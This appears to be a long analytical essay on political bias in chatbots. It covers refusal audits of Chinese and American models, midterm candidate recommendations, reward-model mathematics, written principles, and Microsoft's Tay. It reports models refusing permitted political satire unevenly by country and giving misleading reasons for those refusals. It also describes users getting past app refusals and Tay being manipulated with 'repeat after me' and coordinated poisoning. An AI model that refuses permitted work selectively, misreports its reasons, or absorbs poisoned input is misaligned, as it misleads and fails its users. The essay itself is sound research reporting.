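Chinese models behave much as these rules would suggest. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave models political requests that differed only in their setting. Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse a request set in China than the same request set in a foreign country or a fictional place. General caution is unlikely to explain this difference, since the requests were otherwise identical.

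The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority among China's internet censors, who often leave criticism online but remove posts that could lead people to gather. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether regulation, training text or post-training produced these refusals.

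Some blocking clearly happens outside the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, found that Moonshot's interface rejected 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before the company's Chinese model, Kimi K3, could answer. In early 2025, DeepSeek's interface sometimes replaced an answer with the error message "Content Exists Risk", according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). Other refusals come from the models themselves. In *InfoOps Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests about harmless claims and 18 per cent of requests about claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests than with the harmless ones.

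A low overall refusal rate can hide a concentration of refusals on particular subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5 per cent of prompts in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, but the refusals clustered on subjects such as free speech in China and suffering under communist rule.

When Chinese models do answer, they often give the official position. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to DeepSeek R1, which failed all ten in both Chinese and English. Its displayed reasoning included "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". The test is small, and any benchmark on sovereignty has to take a side, but the quoted words read more like a statement of duty than an opinion picked up from web pages.

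Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of prompts, in both English and Chinese. In the 2026 repetition, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models, again in both languages. A slant that came only from Chinese text should weaken in English, as it does in the American models. DeepSeek's slant remains strong in English, which suggests that post-training contributed to it, although a larger share of Chinese text in pretraining could have a similar effect.

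### Protest flyers about kings and presidents

American models also refuse to criticise some governments, even when the question is in English. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It sent its prompts from Australia, where none of the speech laws in question apply. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports what happened when it asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). On average the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive group and 14 per cent of those about the permissive one. The average conceals large differences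 between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers that the Oversight Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none of the five against Xi Jinping. When it refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, it said its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". The Board warns that a model's explanation of why it refused is not reliable.

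The Board couldn't determine the cause, and named training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. Some of its other results make propaganda in the training data an unlikely explanation, at least in English. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer about Xi, yet it advised against supporting the Chinese Communist Party when the Board asked, and cited human rights. Most of the models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and when they advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, they often mentioned the danger. That looks more like caution, which companies instil in post-training. Google's two models presumably learned from similar text, but one refused 30 per cent of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none.

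Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. Caution about local law doesn't explain this, because people in Taiwan can criticise the government freely. The model may have learned to treat anything about Taiwan's politics as sensitive, whoever the target is. The companies could probably say more, but *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply.

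### Disclosing, filtering and balancing the text

The Nature team wants companies to disclose what they train on. A list of websites would not reveal much, since 88 per cent of the matching pages came from outside known government and news sites. Outsiders would need the text itself, or the company would have to run the overlap test and publish the rate for each language. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect a model's output, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped a refusal. This would help with explicit rules, but not where a company doesn't know that its model has learned to avoid a subject.

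Removing duplicates does not remove all copied state media text. Waight and colleagues found their 3.1 million matches in CulturaX after its makers had already removed duplicates. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, so a filter that looks for whole copies will miss them. A stricter filter could delete repeated passages, which should reduce memorisation because memorisation grows with repetition. But it would also remove quotations from independent reporting, and it would miss the same message in new words. Filtering also cannot restore criticism that censors deleted before anyone collected the pages.

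Balancing sources within each language addresses that gap more directly by giving independent writing more weight. This is feasible in Chinese, which has many writers outside the mainland, but much harder in Turkmen. Cost is another obstacle. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets are often free to read, while independent publishers charge readers and some are suing AI companies over the use of their articles. Paying for independent journalism in more languages would probably achieve more than another round of filtering. But what counts as balanced depends on who defines it, and China's standard also requires several sources for each language and a "reasonable" combination of domestic and foreign data.

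Testing in many languages is the cheapest safeguard, and a company could do it before every release using the Nature team's published code. The company would need to vary the country it asks about as well as the language. The Oversight Board asked only in English, so it could not have found the gap between Chinese and English answers. Comparing only languages would miss a model that refuses to criticise Xi in all of them.

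A company could also close the language gap without removing the influence, for instance by automatically translating every question into English. A model with the same slant in every language would pass a comparison between languages too. Testers therefore also have to compare the answers with facts, for example by checking whether a description of a country's press mentions the journalists its government has jailed.

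## Human raters, written principles and the political lean of chatbots

Post-training probably contributed to DeepSeek's slant on China. It may also affect how chatbots treat political parties in democracies, where most audits have found that chatbots lean left. Post-training is influenced by human raters and by the written principles that companies increasingly use to guide or replace them.

### Two models pick candidates

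On 21 October 2026, about two weeks before the American midterm elections, a research studio called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The studio, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, named only the race and told the models to pick a single candidate without hedging. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times for every race. When they picked a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97 per cent of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92 per cent of the time.

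Those percentages leave out refusals, which 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, counted in Convovo's published data:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

GPT recommended a Democrat in 75 per cent of all 1,437 answers, and Grok recommended a Republican in 66 per cent. Both models often chose candidates who were unlikely to win. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report on the study, notes that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and that Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

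No recommendation here is correct, but a model given no information about the voter has no obvious basis for picking the same party almost everywhere. The test shows the direction of a lean better than its strength. When models must name one candidate, a model that rates one party's candidates slightly higher in nearly every race will produce almost the same figures as one that rates them much higher.

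### Searches and unseen text

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh reran 30 of the races with web search switched off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to answer in five. Grok declined in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is "in the weights" and that Grok's comes from what it searches for.

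The evidence about GPT is strong, since its only input was the question and the names. The evidence about Grok is weaker, because a refusal to choose doesn't show whether the model has a preference. A larger rerun has the same problem, since with search off and the names and parties listed, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. 林 points out that this test changed both search access and the information about the candidates, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

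Search results also depend on the model's queries. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT more often searched for positions on health care and abortion, and sometimes looked up only the Democratic candidate. Grok's searches concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of Grok's answers and X in 41 per cent. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three.

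In Japan, the sources available to chatbots may have led them to recommend a party without anyone planning it. Miyazaki and Hall tested five models from three companies in the week before the general election of 8 February 2026. The models overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to the information the systems could reach, according to Stanford APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research centre. If the researchers are right, a party could gain recommendations just by publishing more material that chatbots can read.

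Convovo also found about 1,240 extra tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, in every request to Grok. The researchers hadn't written this text and couldn't see or remove it. Parikh called it potentially "hidden instructions". It might contain political guidance, as some of Grok's prompts did in 2025, or only describe the search tool. Grok's maker, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond to TechCrunch in time. Without seeing the text, outsiders can't tell whether Grok's lean is a learned bias or the result of an explicit rule.

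### What ChatGPT's users see

OpenAI objected that people don't use ChatGPT the way Convovo had tested it, through a developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation. The ChatGPT and Grok apps had refused to answer the same question. Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and the apps' recommendations largely matched the earlier ones.

An audit of real accounts supports much of OpenAI's objection. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November, a browser extension submitted questions about the election to ChatGPT through each user's account. It submitted every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Only two of the 576 answers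 about whom to vote for endorsed a candidate.

But the audit found that memory tilts answers towards the user's own party. Two AI judges scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which ones had drawn on memory. Switching memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side, a small fraction of a point. The shift was much larger for some users. ChatGPT gave one Michigan Democrat, whose main concern was protecting democracy, an answer rated 0 with memory off, but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on.

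These results are preliminary and measure only the effect of memory, so they would not show a left lean that ChatGPT had both with and without it. The judges came from Anthropic and OpenAI and might share such a lean. OpenAI's objection also leaves out people who use other companies' products built on the developer interface. Those products may behave more like the model that Convovo tested.

Factual errors may mislead voters more than a slight political lean. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested four leading chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, The Washington Post reported in October that chatbots asked to write voter guides sometimes invented races or misidentified candidates.

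### Questionnaires, referendums and swapped names

Most earlier audits gave models political questionnaires, whose results don't always carry over to concrete decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Invisible Coalition Partner*, tested 66 models from 27 families. The models clustered on the centre-left when answering abstract questions, but did not show the same lean when voting on actual Swiss referendums. Grok and Mistral voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, regardless of which political side would have gained. Mistral's approval rate rose from 17 per cent in German to 82 per cent in Romansh, so language affected its votes more than politics did.

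A model can also avoid showing a political lean on a questionnaire by refusing to answer. Brookings' *Is the Politicization of Generative AI Inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer questions in two political quizzes. Those refusals don't show how either model would summarise a politician's speech.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, measured political bias without asking for opinions. They wrote sentences whose correct label didn't depend on who was named, inserted the names of 984 politicians and checked whether the model's label changed. For example, a sentence about a politician's undisclosed business ties should get the label "conflict of interest" whoever the politician is. Across 16 models and three languages, left-wing politicians got more favourable labels than right-wing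 ones. Such a bias could affect a tool that sorts news reports, even if nobody asks it about politics.

### How ratings amplify a majority

The best-understood way for raters to influence a model's politics is through a reward model. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and its training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices. In the usual formula, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out in an equivalent form, only the gap between the scores matters:

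P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Suppose two answers about the minimum wage are equally accurate, but A stresses the gains to workers and B stresses the costs to employers. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the scores that reproduce this split differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. A number called β determines how heavily the penalty counts. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this training, here in slightly different notation:

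new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give A or B, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/0.1), which is about 58. The chatbot now gives A about 98 per cent of the time and B about 2 per cent, although 40 per cent of the raters preferred B.

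The same calculation for other values, again with an even starting choice, gives these shares of A in the chatbot's answers:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

Real training only approximates the formula, and a developer can stop it early, so the 98 per cent figure isn't a forecast for any actual chatbot. But whenever β is below 1, training to the formula's optimum makes the chatbot more one-sided than the people who rated its answers.

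The method also treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's hesitation. Sixty raters who always favour A and 40 who always favour B produce the same gap between A and B as 100 raters who each pick A 60 per cent of the time. This does little harm when the question is which summary is clearer, since most people want roughly the same thing. On political questions, however, it treats a minority's settled view almost as an error.

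Hiring equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters would only partly solve the problem. If they split evenly between two answers, training favours neither and leaves the model's original probabilities unchanged. A model that gave answer A 70 per cent of the time after pretraining would still do so.

### What reward models prefer

Evidence from open reward models doesn't fit well with the common assumption that the raters are liberal graduates who pass on their politics. Elle compared the scores of seven such models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 survey questions. The scores best matched the answers of people from the American South who had less formal education, and matched those of some religious groups and people at the political extremes relatively poorly. The groups ranked similarly across models. Telling the models to take a particular group's perspective did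 not remove the differences.

This finding may be partly an artefact of the measure. A group whose members disagree with each other will look close to any reward model that gives every option nearly the same score, whatever the model has learned. The seven models are also old, mostly from 2023, and the companies behind the leading chatbots don't let outsiders test their reward models in this way.

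Reward models also contain values that no rater supplied, because developers usually build them from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, each based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human choices. In general, the Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships.

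The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models, before any reward training. They also trained their own reward models, using identical data on different base models, and the difference was hard to remove. Although love and freedom don't correspond neatly to left and right, the experiment makes it implausible that a reward model's politics come only from its raters.

Developers have tried to remove some other faults without fully succeeding. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them among the best available. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. The tests covered school mathematics and general knowledge, but the same bias would be harmful in politics, where "economists disagree" is sometimes the most accurate answer.

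Fein and colleagues reduced this fault by finding the direction for uncertainty inside the reward model and removing it, much as earlier researchers had removed gender from word vectors. The method also worked for answer length and position, but it did not work well for sycophancy. They think it is likely to work poorly for other abstract concepts too, including fairness. Political lean is probably another such concept, since it depends on subject, wording and emphasis together.

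### Tracing the lean through training

To find out when a model acquires its political lean, researchers can compare the base model, which has only been through pretraining, with later versions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data. They classified sample documents from each training stage as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also asked each version about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week.

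| Training stage | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation between the data's positions and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Late pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Sample answers | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The base model already leaned mostly towards left-wing policies, though less strongly than the finished model. The post-training data contained less political material than the pretraining text, but that material was more one-sided. Both stages therefore look like plausible sources of the lean.

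The correlations are less informative than they look because they rest on only eight policy issues. The four collections of pretraining text also had very similar politics, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model trained on one would probably match the others nearly as well, so the correlations can't establish that it got its views from its own data. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. They used language models to classify the documents, and the models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

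Preferences between countries seem to arise later, during post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models. They asked which country had acted more justifiably in incidents such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, then swapped the countries' roles and asked again. The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral about China, but the chat version favoured China with odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China during post-training, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it.

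The paper's title overstates what the experiment shows. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side, but with so few models that could be chance (p = 0.125). Base models are also bad at answering questions, and Bladon and Bent accept that theirs might have had preferences that the test failed to detect. A difference between the base and post-trained versions doesn't show that human raters caused it, because post-training also includes sample answers and text written by other models. Waight and colleagues had shown that extra pretraining on scripted Chinese news can shift a model too, so the lean could come from either stage or both.

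Post-training also makes models' answers kinder than people's. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared 18 models with human answers to 406 survey questions and found a small but consistent shift towards kinder, safer and more socially approved answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the chat version was more benevolent than the base version at four of the five sizes tested. On questions about welfare or punishment, the kinder-sounding answer is often the left-wing one, though benevolence is not itself a measure of politics.

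It also limits whose views a chatbot can represent. When Li and colleagues told three models to play selfish people who tolerated harm, the models' answers on harm and social approval stayed at or above the human average. A campaign that used such a model to simulate hard-line voters would get a softened version of their views. The researchers could correct the average by asking each question again without a persona and partly dividing out those default answers.

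One result seems to conflict with this. In the experiment with swapped names, Elbouanani and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced bias, while larger models were more biased. The studies measured different things, which probably explains the conflict. A tuned model is better at its assigned task, so its answer depends more on the sentence and less on the politician's name. When asked for an opinion, the same model may give a clearer and more one-sided one than its base version would.

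### Does accuracy lean left?

The simplest explanation for the lean is the text the models are trained on. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that news, academic writing and social media tend to be liberal, particularly in English. The models in that study leaned left most strongly in English and gave more centrist or right-leaning answers in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian.

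Part of the lean may also come from accuracy. If one party's supporters more often reject a well-established finding, such as that people are warming the climate, an accurate chatbot will disagree with that party more often. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on true and false statements and found that the models tended to lean left. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones did so more.

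Accuracy can justify a chatbot's answer on whether people are warming the climate, but not on whether to tax carbon or make childcare free, because those questions depend on what people value. A reward model trained for truth might still come to favour one side of such questions by association. If the people who write accurately about the climate also tend to support higher taxes on the rich, training the model to score their factual statements highly may lead it to score their opinions highly too, much as word vectors linked nurses with women. That would be a bias even though the model was trained for accuracy. An auditor could look for it by scoring factual claims and value judgements separately instead of using a single left–right score.

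*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because avoiding harm, including everyone and respecting evidence are progressive aims. The benevolence results partly support this. But conservatives also care about harm, such as harm to crime victims or unborn children, so the direction of the lean depends on which harms the developer tells raters to look for. The paper criticises the methods of many audits, yet treats their agreement as convincing evidence of the lean. That agreement is weaker evidence if many of the audits share the same faults, and Barmettler's referendums suggest that some do.

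Grok made its Republican picks with web search and unseen text, and the few picks it made without search were Democrats. The Republican picks show that a company can sell a chatbot that leans right in use. They don't show that a company can train a model with right-leaning weights, so they don't settle whether a left lean is inevitable.

All the explanations could be partly true. The training text probably gives models a mild left-wing lean in English, which sample answers and ratings then strengthen, while some of the lean on factual questions comes from answering accurately. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes in a leading commercial model, because outsiders can't compare its base and finished versions or read its training data.

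### From principles to training signals

Written principles let a company state what it wants instead of leaving this to raters' tastes. Anthropic's researchers described one method, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answer. Next, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Its choices train a reward model, as a human rater's would.

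The formulas above therefore still apply when a model replaces the raters. If the judging model prefers the answer about workers' gains 60 per cent of the time because of how it interprets "fair", training can lead the chatbot to give that answer almost every time. The judging model also carries over values from its own pretraining, as the reward models based on Llama and Gemma did.

Anthropic replaced its early list of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to be able to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms where it can and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, as most professionals do when dealing with the public. Anthropic uses Claude to write training conversations based on the document and to rank possible answers.

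In its Model Spec, first published in 2024, OpenAI similarly tells its models to take an objective point of view by default and not to push an agenda. The company planned from the start to use the document to guide the people who write and rate training answers. It has also trained its reasoning models on the text of safety rules so that they can recall and apply a relevant rule before answering.

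How well this works differs between ChatGPT and the developer interface. In the Princeton audit, outright endorsements were very rare in ChatGPT. Through the developer interface, GPT-6.1 Sol named a candidate in more than three-quarters of its answers to Convovo. Naming a candidate may not in itself break the Model Spec, since the user had demanded a name and the document also directs models to follow users' instructions. But the model named a Democrat almost every time, which is much harder to reconcile with an objective default.

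Claude has also fallen short of even-handedness. In the Oversight Board's flyer tests, it did not apply the same standard for refusals to every leader.

### Who writes the principles

The main objection to written principles is that they move the choice of values from many raters to the few employees who write the principles. Those employees decide whether the model should be "balanced" or "objective", two standards that can conflict. Brookings notes that neutrality has no widely accepted definition and that many critics think true neutrality is impossible.

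The objection is correct, but raters never had much independent power. The company chose them, wrote their guidelines and decided how much their choices counted. A published principle at least lets outsiders see what the company intended and check the model against it, which nobody can do with the unstated preferences of several hundred contractors. Ceron and colleagues argue similarly for publishing what is in the training data, because they consider real political neutrality unattainable.

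Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic trained a model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less stereotyping in a standard test, but the two had similar political leanings. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their judgements with its Model Spec and changed some of the Spec's wording.

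The similar leanings in Anthropic's experiment are less surprising given how the company chose the principles. It kept proposals supported by groups of voters who otherwise disagreed, and left out those that divided them. That is a sensible way to stop a 60 per cent majority from imposing its politics on everyone's chatbot. But it leaves the model without guidance on the questions people disagree about most, so its answers to them still depend on the pretraining text, the judging model and the company's other training data. A company could instead ask people on each side whether an answer treats their view fairly, and reward only answers that satisfy both sides. It would still have to decide which sides count, and what to do when one side is satisfied only by a false answer.

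## Tay, a chatbot that learned from strangers

The raters who judge a chatbot's answers work for a company and follow its guidelines, but Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in March 2016, learned from anyone who wrote to it on Twitter. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours later because it was praising Hitler. Tay is the best-known case of live learning, in which users' messages change a system's behaviour while it is in use.

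### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes its persona as a young American woman who used slang, told jokes, read horoscopes and commented on selfies. Its makers trained it partly on banter by improvisational comedians. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that they had also used anonymised public data, and that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person.

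Tay used the same technology as Xiaoice, a chatbot that Microsoft already ran in China. According to Neff and Nagy, both could store typical exchanges, find those that resembled the current conversation, and rank the possible replies. If new exchanges from Twitter were added to the stored ones, Tay could repeat one user's words in reply to another.

Tay posted its first message on the morning of 23 March. Users soon turned to race and politics, and Tay posted that Hitler was right and that the moon landings were a hoax. It insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer who had been harassed in an online campaign called Gamergate. Some users exploited Tay's ability to comment on pictures to get it to make remarks about Hitler. On the message boards 4chan and 8chan, people shared screenshots of their conversations with Tay and tips for making it repeat racist statements.

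Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. Its first statement, quoted by Fortune, attributed the problem to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that the company had planned a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He accepted full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for not foreseeing the attack, but didn't explain what the vulnerability was.

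Tay came back online a week later, and Microsoft quickly took it down again.

### Repeating and learning

Some of Tay's worst tweets involved no learning. As Walker (2016) explained in the magazine Reason, anyone who told Tay "repeat after me" could make it post whatever they typed next. One user had it repeat a white supremacist slogan. Repeating a phrase didn't require any change in Tay, so its replies to other users could have stayed the same.

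flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post, argues that this feature was the real cause of the failure. It relies on Russell Thomas, a doctoral student at George Mason University, who concluded that Tay used ALICE, an open-source library of hand-written chat rules, or something similar, and that Microsoft had failed to remove the repeat rule. If Thomas was right, a famous example of learned bias was partly an explicit rule that somebody forgot to delete. But Thomas was an outsider inferring how Tay worked, and Microsoft's apology neither confirms nor denies it.

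Repeating users' words doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive messages. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about failing to choose between Katy Perry's music and Taylor Swift's, Tay replied with a comment about rape. According to eWeek, Tay parroted users at first and later produced offensive tweets of its own.

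That order of events fits live learning, but it also fits users getting better at provoking Tay. A nasty reply to a harmless message could have come from other users' tweets that day, from the public data Microsoft used before launch, or from a poor match between the message and a stored reply. Only the first would be live learning. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would have to put the same neutral questions to a copy of Tay saved before launch and a copy saved 16 hours later. Microsoft's apology mentions no such comparison. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* says that a post-mortem can clarify the programming choices and what the trolls did, but that there are limits to how far anyone can interpret a machine-learning system.

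The public record doesn't show how many of Tay's roughly 93,000 tweets repeated users' words, or even whether live learning caused most of the damage.

### Why Xiaoice fared better

Microsoft had released Xiaoice in 2014, and it had attracted a large audience without a comparable scandal. Figures published in 2016 for the size of that audience range from 15 million people on the social network Weibo, in Fortune's launch-day report, to 40 million users, in Lee's apology. Some coverage called Xiaoice the "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. But Neff and Nagy describe the two programs' code as functionally similar, so Xiaoice's better behavior was probably due in large part to its environment.

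Neff and Nagy note that Twitter was open and had a known culture of harassment and pranks, while the Chinese networks were less public. Pranks are more fun with an audience, and on Twitter everyone could see the result. They think people's ideas of what a chatbot is for also matter, along with the platforms' features. Microsoft meant Tay to be a fun companion, but many Twitter users treated it as something to experiment on.

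China's restrictions on speech may also have helped Xiaoice. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student's course submission at Harvard, reports speculation that they did. People who expect censors to delete a political post have less reason to teach politics to a chatbot. If that is the explanation, Xiaoice was no safer by design than Tay, and government censorship did the filtering for Microsoft.

Xiaoice had also taken part in more than 10 billion conversations by 2016, so a group that added 100,000 hostile ones would have contributed one in every 100,000. Tay had no history on Twitter to dilute the abuse. Neither Microsoft nor its critics seem to have tested whether this difference mattered. Even many friendly conversations give little protection on subjects that friendly users rarely bring up.

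### How a few people can supply most of the examples

Suppose 100,000 ordinary users send a chatbot five messages each, while an organised group of 200 people send 500 each. The group makes up 0.2 per cent of the users but sends 100,000 of the 600,000 messages, or 17 per cent. If one in 500 of the ordinary users' messages mentions the Holocaust, and all of the group's messages do, then the group sends 100,000 of the 101,000 messages the chatbot can learn from on that subject, or 99 per cent.

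Nothing in the group's messages marks them as abuse. A tweet that denies the Holocaust is an example of how people talk, just like a tweet that uses new slang, and Microsoft wanted Tay to pick up the slang. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) point out that Tay could not judge whether the people teaching it were credible. Measuring success by engagement would make this worse. Xiaoice's lead developer said that the most important part of an interaction is the interaction itself, and by that standard a long exchange with a troll would count as a success.

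Bryson's argument that no algorithm can separate stereotypes from other regularities using data alone also applies to Tay. Someone has to decide what a system should not learn, and when it learns live from users, they have to decide before it receives the users' messages.

### Users or designers

Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay and found that many people saw it as a victim. These people thought Tay reflected the behavior of others, and they blamed Twitter, millennials or humanity in general. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to the murderous machines of science fiction.

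Several designers and writers blamed Microsoft. Neff and Nagy quote Caroline Sinders, who called a bot that people can teach to be racist a design flaw. They also quote Quinn, who said that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) wrote that Microsoft should have known better because the state of the art was already higher, but credited the company with taking responsibility for its mistake. Bryson contrasted the company with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who insisted that anyone who held him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency.

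Miller and colleagues make the most general case against the designers. In 2008 they had already argued that not knowing how a learning system will behave is itself an ethical lapse, shared by the people who design, train and deploy it. They think software that learns from the public always has a weakness of this kind, so developers should expect it to misbehave even if they don't know how.

Lee replied, in effect, that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. That would be a fair defence against an obscure attack, but it is a poor one for a feature that let strangers dictate what a Microsoft account posted on a platform notorious for harassment. Researchers had also known for years that people mistreat chatbots. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study by De Angeli and colleagues, which found that users tended to dominate computer agents and be rude to them.

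The people who dictated the slogans are still to blame, however much blame Microsoft deserves. The bot itself can't be blamed. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) argue in *Tay is you* that responsibility requires agency and rationality, so people have to answer for what a bot does.

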